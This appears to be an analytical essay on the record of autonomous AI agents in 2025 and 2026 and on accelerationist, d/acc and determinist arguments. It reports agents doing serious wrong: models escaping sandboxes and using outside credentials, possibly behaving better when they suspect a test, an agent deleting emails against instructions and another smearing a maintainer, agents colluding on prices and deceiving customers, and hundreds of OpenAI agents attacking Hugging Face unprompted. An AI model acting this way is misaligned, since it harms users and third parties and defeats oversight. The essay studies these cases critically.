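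Anthropic's recent models are the clearest large-scale example of repair. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but without some of the safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations must apply to use it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that in controlled tests Mythos 5.2 was less likely than earlier models to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

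That is a twelvefold improvement within one family of models, while the models were also becoming more capable. It's strong evidence that bad habits trained into a model need not be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, because Anthropic could still retrain and withdraw the model it was repairing, and their argument concerns a system that would no longer allow that.

A more serious problem is that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it suspected one in half of the scenarios, its rate of misbehaviour in the other half would be 6.2%, still far below 39%. Suspicion could explain the whole improvement only if the model suspected a test in about 92% of the scenarios. The UK's AI Security Institute reported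 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its own tests, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the two sets of tests differ, so much of the improvement is probably real. But the published figures can't rule out that the model has mainly become better at recognising tests.

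Records of real use are less open to this doubt. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, the version in between, it found the model getting around controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always to finish the user's task. It found no sign of long-term deception. At that rate, a million completions could include up to a hundred such cases, not counting any that monitoring missed.

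## What has happened when AI agents were given real autonomy?

Anthropic's monitoring covered agents working for its own staff, who could step in. In 2025 and 2026 people also gave agents wallets, shops and email accounts, often with much less supervision.

### What became of the Automatons

People registered more than 18,000 Automatons within days of the launch in February 2026, according to *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026). At first Sigil Wen paid many of their bills himself. He told interviewers that he was adding server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. TBPN Digest describes him as vague about which strategies made money. He said a profitable agent has no more reason than a human trader to advertise its method. He expected most Automatons to fail and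 a few to do very well.

There seems to be no independent count of how many agents survived or what they earned. Registration is weak evidence that an agent is running, because signing up is cheap and the entry remains after the agent stops. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public register of agents kept on several blockchains. On Base, the blockchain that carries most of these agents' payments, about 51,000 agents had registered by mid-May, and only 26.9% of them had a valid registration file.

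Individual accounts are discouraging. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, a developer called vmxd read the code of a project advertised in nearly the same words as the Automaton and found a user's report of a 14-day run. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model use and earned nothing. It had no customers, so it kept writing sales material for imaginary ones, with goals such as "Create live proposal batch #265". Its output was the kind of slop Buterin had predicted such agents would produce.

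In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, another agent, which calls itself Fortune Cat, describes running on Wen's Conway Cloud. After more than 230 hours it had about $7.61 left. The post lists four ways for an agent to make money, gives no earnings for any of them, and ends by asking readers for tips. Fortune Cat also claims to have created 371 child agents, all of which have stopped. Nobody has confirmed this. If it's true, the agent copied itself easily but couldn't keep the copies running, so an agent that doubles every month is still a long way off.

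The payment records are better evidence, because every payment made with x402, the standard Automatons use, appears on a public blockchain. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 30 days. They totaled $639,049, an average of about five and a half cents each. There were five times as many sellers as buyers, and the average seller took in less than $8 over the 30 days.

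Much of this may not be trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137 million payments made between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets. Some of those groups may be honest companies moving money between their own accounts, but none of these payments is evidence that one agent sold something to a stranger. Faking activity costs almost nothing, since intermediaries pay the blockchain's fees. Of the $44 million that changed hands, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to a named service, though up to $20 million might be genuine. Among sellers in the main catalogue that had ever received a payment, the median had earned $3.96 in total.

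These figures cover all agents that use x402, so a few Automatons may have done well unnoticed, though there was very little money for them to earn.

### Six agents and one five-dollar sale

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese research project, is the best-documented attempt at a self-funding agent. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks from late March. Each began with $600 and would stop when the money ran out. The researchers deleted a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and told the agents they were artificial life.

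No agent earned enough to keep running. From 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, enough for eight hours of operation, for a book of essays by the agent sami. This was the first money any of the six had earned on its own initiative.

sami's blog gives different figures. The post by samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, reports a $50 contract for building a bot, which the researchers may have left out because they count only work that nobody assigned. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times the $30 a day that sami names as its budget, so it looks like a multiplication and not a record of spending. That's a reason to be careful with Fortune Cat's account too.

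Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the poor earnings. Websites require phone numbers and tests that only humans are supposed to pass, and sami wrote that one publishing platform had banned it and another had suspended it, without explanation. The agents were also much worse at finding something worth doing than at doing what somebody asked. They ran on models from the first half of 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more capable models may be better at finding customers.

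The agents did little harm. One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. The researchers saw no agent try to escape its limits or seize resources, even without the standard instruction. They add that this does not guarantee safety, because people controlled the money and could stop any agent.

People have lost far more money speculating on AI agents' tokens than running the agents. Speculators briefly valued a token named after Wen's project at more than $11 million before the price collapsed. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) studied 11 funds that AI agents supposedly managed, and found that the 925,323 people who held the agents' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million, about $207 each. These losses came from the market correcting the tokens' prices, while the funds themselves still showed over $30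 million in unrealised gains. Public records often can't show whether software or a person made the funds' trades.

### Shops with an AI manager

Agents do better when someone else provides the location and the customers. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real businesses, let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work.

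Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, managed it poorly. Anthropic reported that a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and it didn't accept. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The shop lost roughly a fifth of its starting $1,000 in about a month.

The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described that December, went better. Claudius had newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as having to check costs before quoting a price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business became profitable. Claudius still had a weak grasp of the law. It offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and was ready to lock in a price for onions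 months ahead until an employee mentioned that the United States banned onion futures in 1958.

Customers who set out to fool the agent could still do so. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters quickly manipulated it into giving away nearly everything, including a PlayStation 5. It lost more than $1,000.

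In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent named Luna. Luna hires the staff, picks the goods, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Bloomberg covered the shop under the headline *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Andon Labs then opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company says Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because the fresh ones kept spoiling. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

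These mistakes were easy to spot and cost the owner a little money, so the owner had good reason to fix them. A spending limit can keep such losses small. In Anthropic's *project deal* (2026), Claude agents traded goods for the company's staff. One owner allowed an agent to buy itself a single present for under $5, and it bid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

Some misconduct is profitable, though. In an experiment that Harvard (2026) reported, profit-seeking agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns, told customers that defects were normal variation, and agreed on prices with competitors. Three of them formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The researchers thought the best models negotiated as well as a top business student. Mona's owner would want to know about the eggs, but an owner whose agent had joined a cartel would see only good profits. Better models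 improved Claudius's shopkeeping, and they would probably also make agents better at colluding.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Early in 2026, a free program called OpenClaw gave many more people an agent, usually with access to their accounts. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote the first version. The program connects a language model to the user's messaging apps and tools, and runs the model on a schedule so it can act without a request.

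In February, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without waiting. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer and ended the program. The agent had lost her instruction to wait when it shortened its record of their conversation. She lost some emails but stopped it within minutes because it was her agent and she happened to be watching.

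Scott Shambaugh had a harder time with somebody else's agent. He helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and that month he turned down a contribution from an OpenClaw agent because the project wanted that work to come from people. The agent looked him up and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh could reply in public, but he couldn't switch the agent off and didn't know whose it was. Its owner came forward days later but stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh had no one to hold to account even though the harm was clear.

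The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site for agents only, on 28 January. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes his claim that his own agent built the whole site without any human-written code. By 2 February Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which warns that data from the site may be unreliable because it was so new and growing so fast. A report by the security company Wiz, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), showed that this warning was justified. Wiz found that anyone could read a Moltbook database containing the agents' access keys. It also found that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that nothing stopped a human from posting as an agent. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

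How the agents influenced one another is less clear. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found "selective social regulation", meaning that agents pushed back against some of the risky instructions that others posted. Vaid's agents, by contrast, mostly copied a cheat once they had seen it succeed. This may be because Vaid's agents gained something by copying, while agents on Moltbook lost nothing by objecting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects people to send agents into many places like Moltbook. He wrote in *Import AI 443* (2026) that people would have to work very hard to make sure the agents "remain our emissaries" and aren't swayed by one another.

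OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and Reuters reported in March that Meta had bought Moltbook. Meta's ownership partly solves Shambaugh's problem, because a victim can identify and contact the company.

### The benefits so far

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and counted how often people judged the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

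Whether a 41.3% success rate is useful depends on the cost of checking the work. If a freelancer charges $200 for a job, a client could first spend $10 on an agent and $30 on having someone check the result, then hire the freelancer only if the agent's work isn't good enough. This saves money on average if the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. At 2.5% the client loses an average of $35 a job, and at 41.3% she saves about $43. If checking costs $100 because only an expert can tell good work from bad, she loses money even with the best agent. So the same progress may be worth a lot in animation, where a client can judge the work herself, and much less in structural engineering, where she would need an expert.

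The results also help to explain the Automatons' failure. A freelance project comes with a client, a description of the work and a price, which the self-funding agents couldn't find. People may therefore be able to get most of the economic benefit of agents without the kind of autonomy Wen wanted. A person can choose the job, let the agent work alone, and then check the result.

Checking agents' work is becoming the hard part of using them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and the same employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write,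 and many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Agents at such a company can gain autonomy without anyone deciding to grant it, because people run out of time to read their work.

Consumers are adopting agents quickly too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, CNA reported. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September for customers on its more expensive plans, and according to Fortune opened them on 2 December to anyone paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Setting up an account is easy, though, and Zuckerberg's figure doesn't show how many people give Muse tasks where a mistake would matter to them.

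### An attack that nobody ordered

The most serious incident of the period happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing what its models could do. About 700 of its agents spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two people from METR wrote it with a contractor for Redwood Research.

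Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had each gone wrong separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she called what they found a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. The worry is that more capable agents will either conceal an attack like this one or succeed in something much worse. Dario Amodei also saw a warning of worse to come, and proposals to slow AI down followed within months. OpenAI itself took a similar view, according to the headline of *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

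Others were less alarmed. They pointed out that the damage was limited and, like Mathias Biilmann, thought OpenAI should answer for a test it had run. On this view, calling the incident a warning to the world shifts attention from OpenAI's responsibility to the dangers of AI in general.

OpenAI can be at fault and the incident can still be a warning about capable agents in general. If the main cause was carelessness at one company, penalties and better supervision should prevent similar incidents there and elsewhere. If capable agents tend to behave this way when a task is hard enough, careful companies will have incidents too, only fewer. One case isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but similar reports from other developers, or their absence over a year or two of honest disclosure, would help.

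The argument about release also applies poorly to this attack. OpenAI hadn't sold these agents to anyone, so this wasn't a case of releasing a product and letting the market correct it. Accelerationists can fairly say that early release wasn't to blame and that a law delaying release would not have prevented the attack. They can add that people caught it, studied it and published the results within weeks. But the market forces they rely on played little part. Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer in this matter and couldn't take its business elsewhere, and no competitor was offering a safer test.

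The incident is also awkward for the alignment-first side, because many of its proposals amount to keeping a system in the laboratory until it is safe. The earlier example of a company choosing between a small public trial and a period of laboratory work assumed that the laboratory work did no harm. Suppose instead that testing a dangerous system in the laboratory does as much damage as the trial. If both methods catch the danger 80% of the time, the value of waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.34, below the trial's 0.43. Waiting is safer only if the laboratory contains the system. Anyone worried about misaligned agents therefore has to care about how companies use them internally, long before release.

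### What small failures reveal about large ones

Most failures in 2025 and 2026 were small, and people corrected most of them. Wallets ran out of money, baristas refused to cook eggs, and Claudius went from losing money to making it within the year. Accelerationists can fairly count this in their favour. Anyone who predicted in February that thousands of agents with wallets would soon cause a disaster was wrong.

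The record is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if all 18,000 registered Automatons actually ran and none caused a disaster, the risk could plausibly be as high as one in 6,000 per agent, since there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters. At that risk, ten million agents would cause about 1,700 disasters. If ten million agents ran without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk would fall to about one in 3.3 million. But this arithmetic treats every agent as a separate test, and agents that share a model can all fail together.

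It also assumes that future agents will resemble current ones. The Automatons were harmless partly because they were bad at business. An agent that can't find a single customer can't corner a market, and its failure doesn't show what it would have done with the money if it had succeeded. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes like Mona's, which may look like progress in safety even if agents become no less willing to fix prices.

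The Hugging Face attack is more informative than any number of cases of agents going bankrupt, because it took skill. It shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale towards something nobody wanted, and that in July 2026 people could still stop them. It doesn't show how often this would happen among the millions of agents now in people's homes and offices, which have different tasks and limits, or whether people could stop a stronger group. Waiting for enough cases to calculate a rate isn't a safe way to find out, since a single case might do too much harm. Developers can look for early signs in their own records, as OpenAI and METR did after the attack, but they would have to do this before an attack happens.

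## Can the direction of AI be chosen at all?

Early signs of trouble in a developer's records help only if people can respond by building something different. Some accelerationists doubt that people can, based on arguments from physics or economics, and advise developing AI faster instead of trying to steer it. Buterin and others reply that people have steered technology before, often by changing which inventions came first.

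### What thermodynamics predicts

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Beff Jezos and bayeslord, begins with the origin of life. They rely on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, in which matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs more energy and releases more heat. Living things that copy themselves use more energy than those that don't, so on this account physics favours life. Intelligence helps organisms find energy, and companies and states compete for it on a larger scale. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They want e/acc to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

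The argument combines a physical claim about which changes are likely, a prediction that civilisation will keep growing, and a judgement that this growth is good, but the first does not imply the second, nor the second the third.

The physical claim rests partly on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

P(change) ÷ P(exact reverse) = e^S,

where S is the entropy that the change produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A change with an S of 10 is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon describes arrangements of matter that are better at acquiring energy and giving off heat as "exponentially more likely". But the exponential in Crooks's formula compares a process with the same process run backwards. It explains why ash doesn't turn back into a log, but not whether the log will burn in the first place. A log in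 a dry shed could release plenty of heat, and may still be there in fifty years because nobody lights it.

In 2016, England and two colleagues published a formula that compares different outcomes. One term is the energy a system absorbs along the way, but another reflects how easily the system can reach each outcome. Nobody has worked out those terms for an economy.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the idea at the core of e/acc as a principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. Heat production alone does not support that prediction, because a forest fire gives off heat much faster than a living forest does, and a nuclear war would give it off faster still. Verdon could answer that energy use over millions of years is what matters, and that a burnt forest soon stops giving off extra heat. This version of the theory is better, but it makes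 self-destruction the worst possible failure, so its supporters have to ask, like anyone else, whether haste makes self-destruction more likely.

Total energy use also doesn't measure most of what the two sides disagree about. A world of automated factories making things for one another could use as much power as a world of healthy, free people. Beff Jezos and bayeslord try to address this by claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They give no evidence, and even if they are right, a conscious civilisation could still be cruel or have no room for humans.

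The accelerationist case against central control relies on Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which links faster adaptation to greater variety. Suppose all firms start at the same size, and half grow by 20% a year while the other half don't grow. Average growth starts at 10% and rises to 10.9% after a year, because the growing firms now make up more of the economy. If every firm grew by 10%, the average would stay there. This is a sound reason to let people experiment, but the theorem applies equally whether firms grow by selling better medicine or by dumping waste in rivers.

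Beff Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators' models are far too simple to control something as chaotic as an economy. That is a good objection to planning everything, but steering often requires much less knowledge. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. They needed to know what those chemicals did to ozone, but they didn't need to understand how the world economy worked.

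The value judgement has the least support. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe would prefer to recycle her nutrients. Her tumour is very good at capturing energy and growing, but that doesn't make it good. Verdon told Lex Fridman that by the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically". Physics might give some support to "grander", but "better" is Verdon's own value judgement.

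In the same conversation, Verdon said that pessimism about the future makes a bad future more likely, and that he started the movement partly to spread optimism. If beliefs can change the future, physics alone does not determine where civilisation is going. He may mean only that civilisation tends to grow and that people can help or hinder its growth. That is plausible, and it leaves people a lot of influence over the direction civilisation takes.

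### Inventions that come when they can

The founders of Mechanize reach a similar conclusion without appealing to thermodynamics. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that these will include agents that replace human workers entirely. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten this or let others do it.

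Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that separate people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They also point to similarities between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army, much as in Spain.

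Simultaneous invention shows that few inventions depend on one genius. It's weaker evidence that every possible invention arrives on time. Suppose that in a given decade each possible invention has two independent inventors on average, scattered at random. About 59% then have two or more inventors, 27% have one, and 14% have none. More than two-thirds of the inventions made that decade are therefore multiple discoveries, even though some possible inventions are missed. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used a model of this kind in 1963. After a second decade at the same rate, fewer than 2% would still be missing. The model therefore supports Barnett and colleagues on what people eventually invent, but the order in which inventions appear depends largely on chance or on who pays the inventors.

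In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives examples of societies that had what they needed to develop a technology but didn't develop it. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, but Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and built long paved roads without ever using carts. Historians often attribute this to a lack of animals to pull them, an explanation Drago rejects because people can push a wheelbarrow. He also doubts that modern AI had to arrive when it did. Google chose to publish the design of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, and donors backed OpenAI when it was a nonprofit that promised them no return. Someone else might have done the same a few years later, but neither side can test this.

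### Cloning, Concorde and the bomb

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have given up some technologies, but they argue that restrictions fail when a technology quickly gives an overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. In their view, people can do without nuclear power because coal and gas heat their homes almost as well, but countries did not give up nuclear weapons because nothing else gives them the same military advantage.

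Human cloning is the counterexample that Barnett and colleagues take most seriously. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, since the clones would have to grow up, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view. That is fair, but it means cloning can't be evidence for their view either until much later this century.

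Supersonic passenger flight is another case. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, and no airline has flown that fast since. It fits the rule quite well, because slower aircraft also get people across the Atlantic and burn much less fuel. But the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, which closed off routes such as New York to Los Angeles. The ban therefore contributed to Concorde's poor economics. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift it, so a determinist can say that the ban only delayed the technology. However, half a century is a long delay, and accelerationists themselves think that delaying AI by a few years would cause millions of deaths.

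Even nuclear weapons support only part of the claim that a technology's direction can't be chosen. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, South Africa dismantled the ones it built, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Nobody prevented the invention, but treaties and alliances affected who had the weapons and what they did with them. Who controls AI systems is likewise a large part of AI's direction.

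Drago thinks the rule can't be proven wrong, because anyone can say that a technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage. One way to test it is to ask in advance whether a technology has a good substitute. The obvious substitute for an agent that works without supervision is an agent whose work somebody checks. Barnett and colleagues think supervised agents will lose to unsupervised ones. They argue that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.

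Suppose a person paid $50 an hour spends ten minutes checking each hour of an AI agent's work. The checks cost $8.33 per hour of work, so a firm saves money by dropping them if the mistakes they would catch cost it less than that. This will be true of more agents as they improve, so Barnett and colleagues are right that the pressure towards autonomy will grow. But checking would stay worthwhile for longer if firms were liable for harm to strangers, so the incentives that supposedly fix the course of technology depend partly on laws that people can change.

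The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago compares this to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to start one. Someone can believe without contradiction that an outcome is fixed and still want to reach it sooner. But the invitation implies that effort affects when a technology arrives. If effort can bring one technology forward and not another, it can also change which comes first.

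### Putting the shield before the sword

This is the idea of differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against advanced nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it to attack. Bostrom is close to a determinist about the long run. In *Superintelligence* he conjectured that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. He cares about the order in which they arrive because it may decide whether humanity survives to obtain the rest.

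In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for funders and regulators. They described three kinds of technology that lower risk. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as a lock does for a gun. Defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less danger. Drago's best example is a substitute, renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar for years while they were too expensive to compete, and renewables now often compete with fossil fuels on cost.

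A simple model shows why the order in which technologies arrive matters separately from how fast they arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology and the defence against it each have a 10% chance per year of arriving, so each takes ten years on average. People are exposed whenever the dangerous technology has arrived and the defence hasn't.

| Policy | Chance that the defence comes first | Average years of exposure |
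|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 5.0 |
| Both arrive twice as fast | 50% | 2.5 |
| Both arrive half as fast | 50% | 10.0 |
| Only the danger slows to half speed | 67% | 3.3 |
| Only the defence doubles in speed | 67% | 1.7 |
| The defence doubles and the danger halves | 80% | 1.0 |

Speeding up or slowing down both technologies equally still leaves the order in which they arrive to chance. Doubling the speed of the defence alone helps more than doubling the speed of both, and it needs no ban or treaty. Accelerationists can point out that slowing both equally makes exposure longer. The model doesn't account for the possibility that people take less care when they hurry. It also assumes that funders can speed up one technology without the other. If research on the defence brings the danger forward just as much, the effect is the same as speeding up both.

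### What Buterin counts as defence

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) depicts the choice as one faced by a person with danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. His programme, d/acc, favours technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, preferably without a central authority that decides whom to protect.

Clean indoor air is a good example. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill germs before anyone breathes them in. If sitting in a room with an infected person carries a 63% chance of infection, removing three-quarters of the virus from the air lowers the chance to 22% in the standard model of airborne infection. Filters also work on viruses that nobody has identified yet, and they can't infect anyone. Buterin's other examples include faster vaccines, software mathematically proven free of certain flaws, and Community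 Notes, the system on X that shows a correction when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. He also cited satellite internet, which kept Ukrainians online during the Russian invasion, but that example is less clear-cut because Ukraine's army has used the same satellites to control attack drones.

Few of these make much money, because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. In 2018 Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way to fund such projects called quadratic funding. People give what they like, and a central fund tops up each project until its total is

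(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

where each c is one person's gift. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets only $100. The formula directs money to projects that help many people a little. It also rewards anyone who can pass off one donor as a hundred, so the fund has to check who the donors are.

Private investors have shown some interest too. When Buterin appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the hosts advertised a twelve-week programme for founders of defensive companies. Its organisers paid living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Investors spend far more on frontier AI, but a filter company needs much less money than an AI laboratory.

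Design, like funding, can favour defence. Buterin prefers AI tools with a short feedback distance, which keep a person involved at every step.

### When attackers have the same tools

An obvious objection to d/acc is that the same AI can serve both attack and defence. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an AI tool can find 18 of them. If the program's owners run the tool first and repair what it finds, attackers with the same tool will find nothing. If the attackers run it first, they have 18 ways in. Whether the tool favours defence or attack depends on who gets it first and how quickly the owners can install repairs, so a developer could favour defence by giving owners a few weeks' head start.

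That start helps less if attackers later get a stronger tool that finds the last two flaws. Mathematical proof is a better defence here, because if the owners have proved that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, a cleverer attacker can't find one. But the proof doesn't stop the attacker from tricking an employee into handing over a password.

A harder objection is that AI may improve faster than any defence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin discussed how a small lead could become a takeover if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose two developers' systems each double in capability every year and one developer is three months ahead. The leader's system is then always about 19% more capable. But suppose growth keeps accelerating, so that each system's capability heads towards infinity at a fixed date, with the rival's date three months after the leader's. Ten years before the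 leader's date, its system is only 2.5% more capable than the rival's. Three months before, it is twice as capable, and nine days before, eleven times as capable. Real growth would level off at some point, but perhaps too late to prevent a takeover.

Some people respond that a careful developer should be the one to get ahead. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues against the blogger Scott Alexander's version of this idea, "plan C", in which safety-minded companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin argues that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, since both plans ask everyone else to trust whoever wins. He claims only "medium confidence" in his views. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also warned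 that if several companies adopt the plan, each will treat the others' progress as a threat, and the plan itself will create the race they are trying to win.

His alternative is to spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several countries so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model, and he sympathises with companies that publish their weights. Dividing the weights suits a model too dangerous for anyone to control alone, while publishing them suits one that strengthens defenders more than attackers. Someone still has to decide which kind a new model is, and they can't reverse a decision to publish.

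None of this fully answers the objection about speed. Distributed defences need time to spread, and if one system could get far ahead of the others within weeks, hospitals and power companies wouldn't have installed them yet. Buterin partly accepts this, which is why he would also welcome a few years' delay. If AI advances more gradually, d/acc looks much stronger, and clean air and sound software are worth having in either case.

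### Buterin and Verdon in debate

Buterin and Verdon argued about this for more than an hour and a half on a podcast that a16z crypto released on 25 March 2026. Eddy Lazzarin, the firm's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, joined them. They began with thermodynamics and went on to open source, slowing AI, and artificial life.

Verdon and Buterin both favour open-source software and fear that a few organisations will control AI. Verdon had told Lex Fridman that some safety proposals could help big AI companies use regulation against smaller rivals. Coinlive reported that Buterin told Verdon he lies awake worrying that AI could make an authoritarian government permanent. Past dictatorships left gaps through which people could escape or organise, but a government could use AI to watch everyone and stop dissent before it formed.

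Buterin also fears that dangerous AI will fall into the wrong hands, and open publication makes this more likely. He therefore needs good defences, while Verdon can support publishing everything without them because he thinks competition will deal with bad actors.

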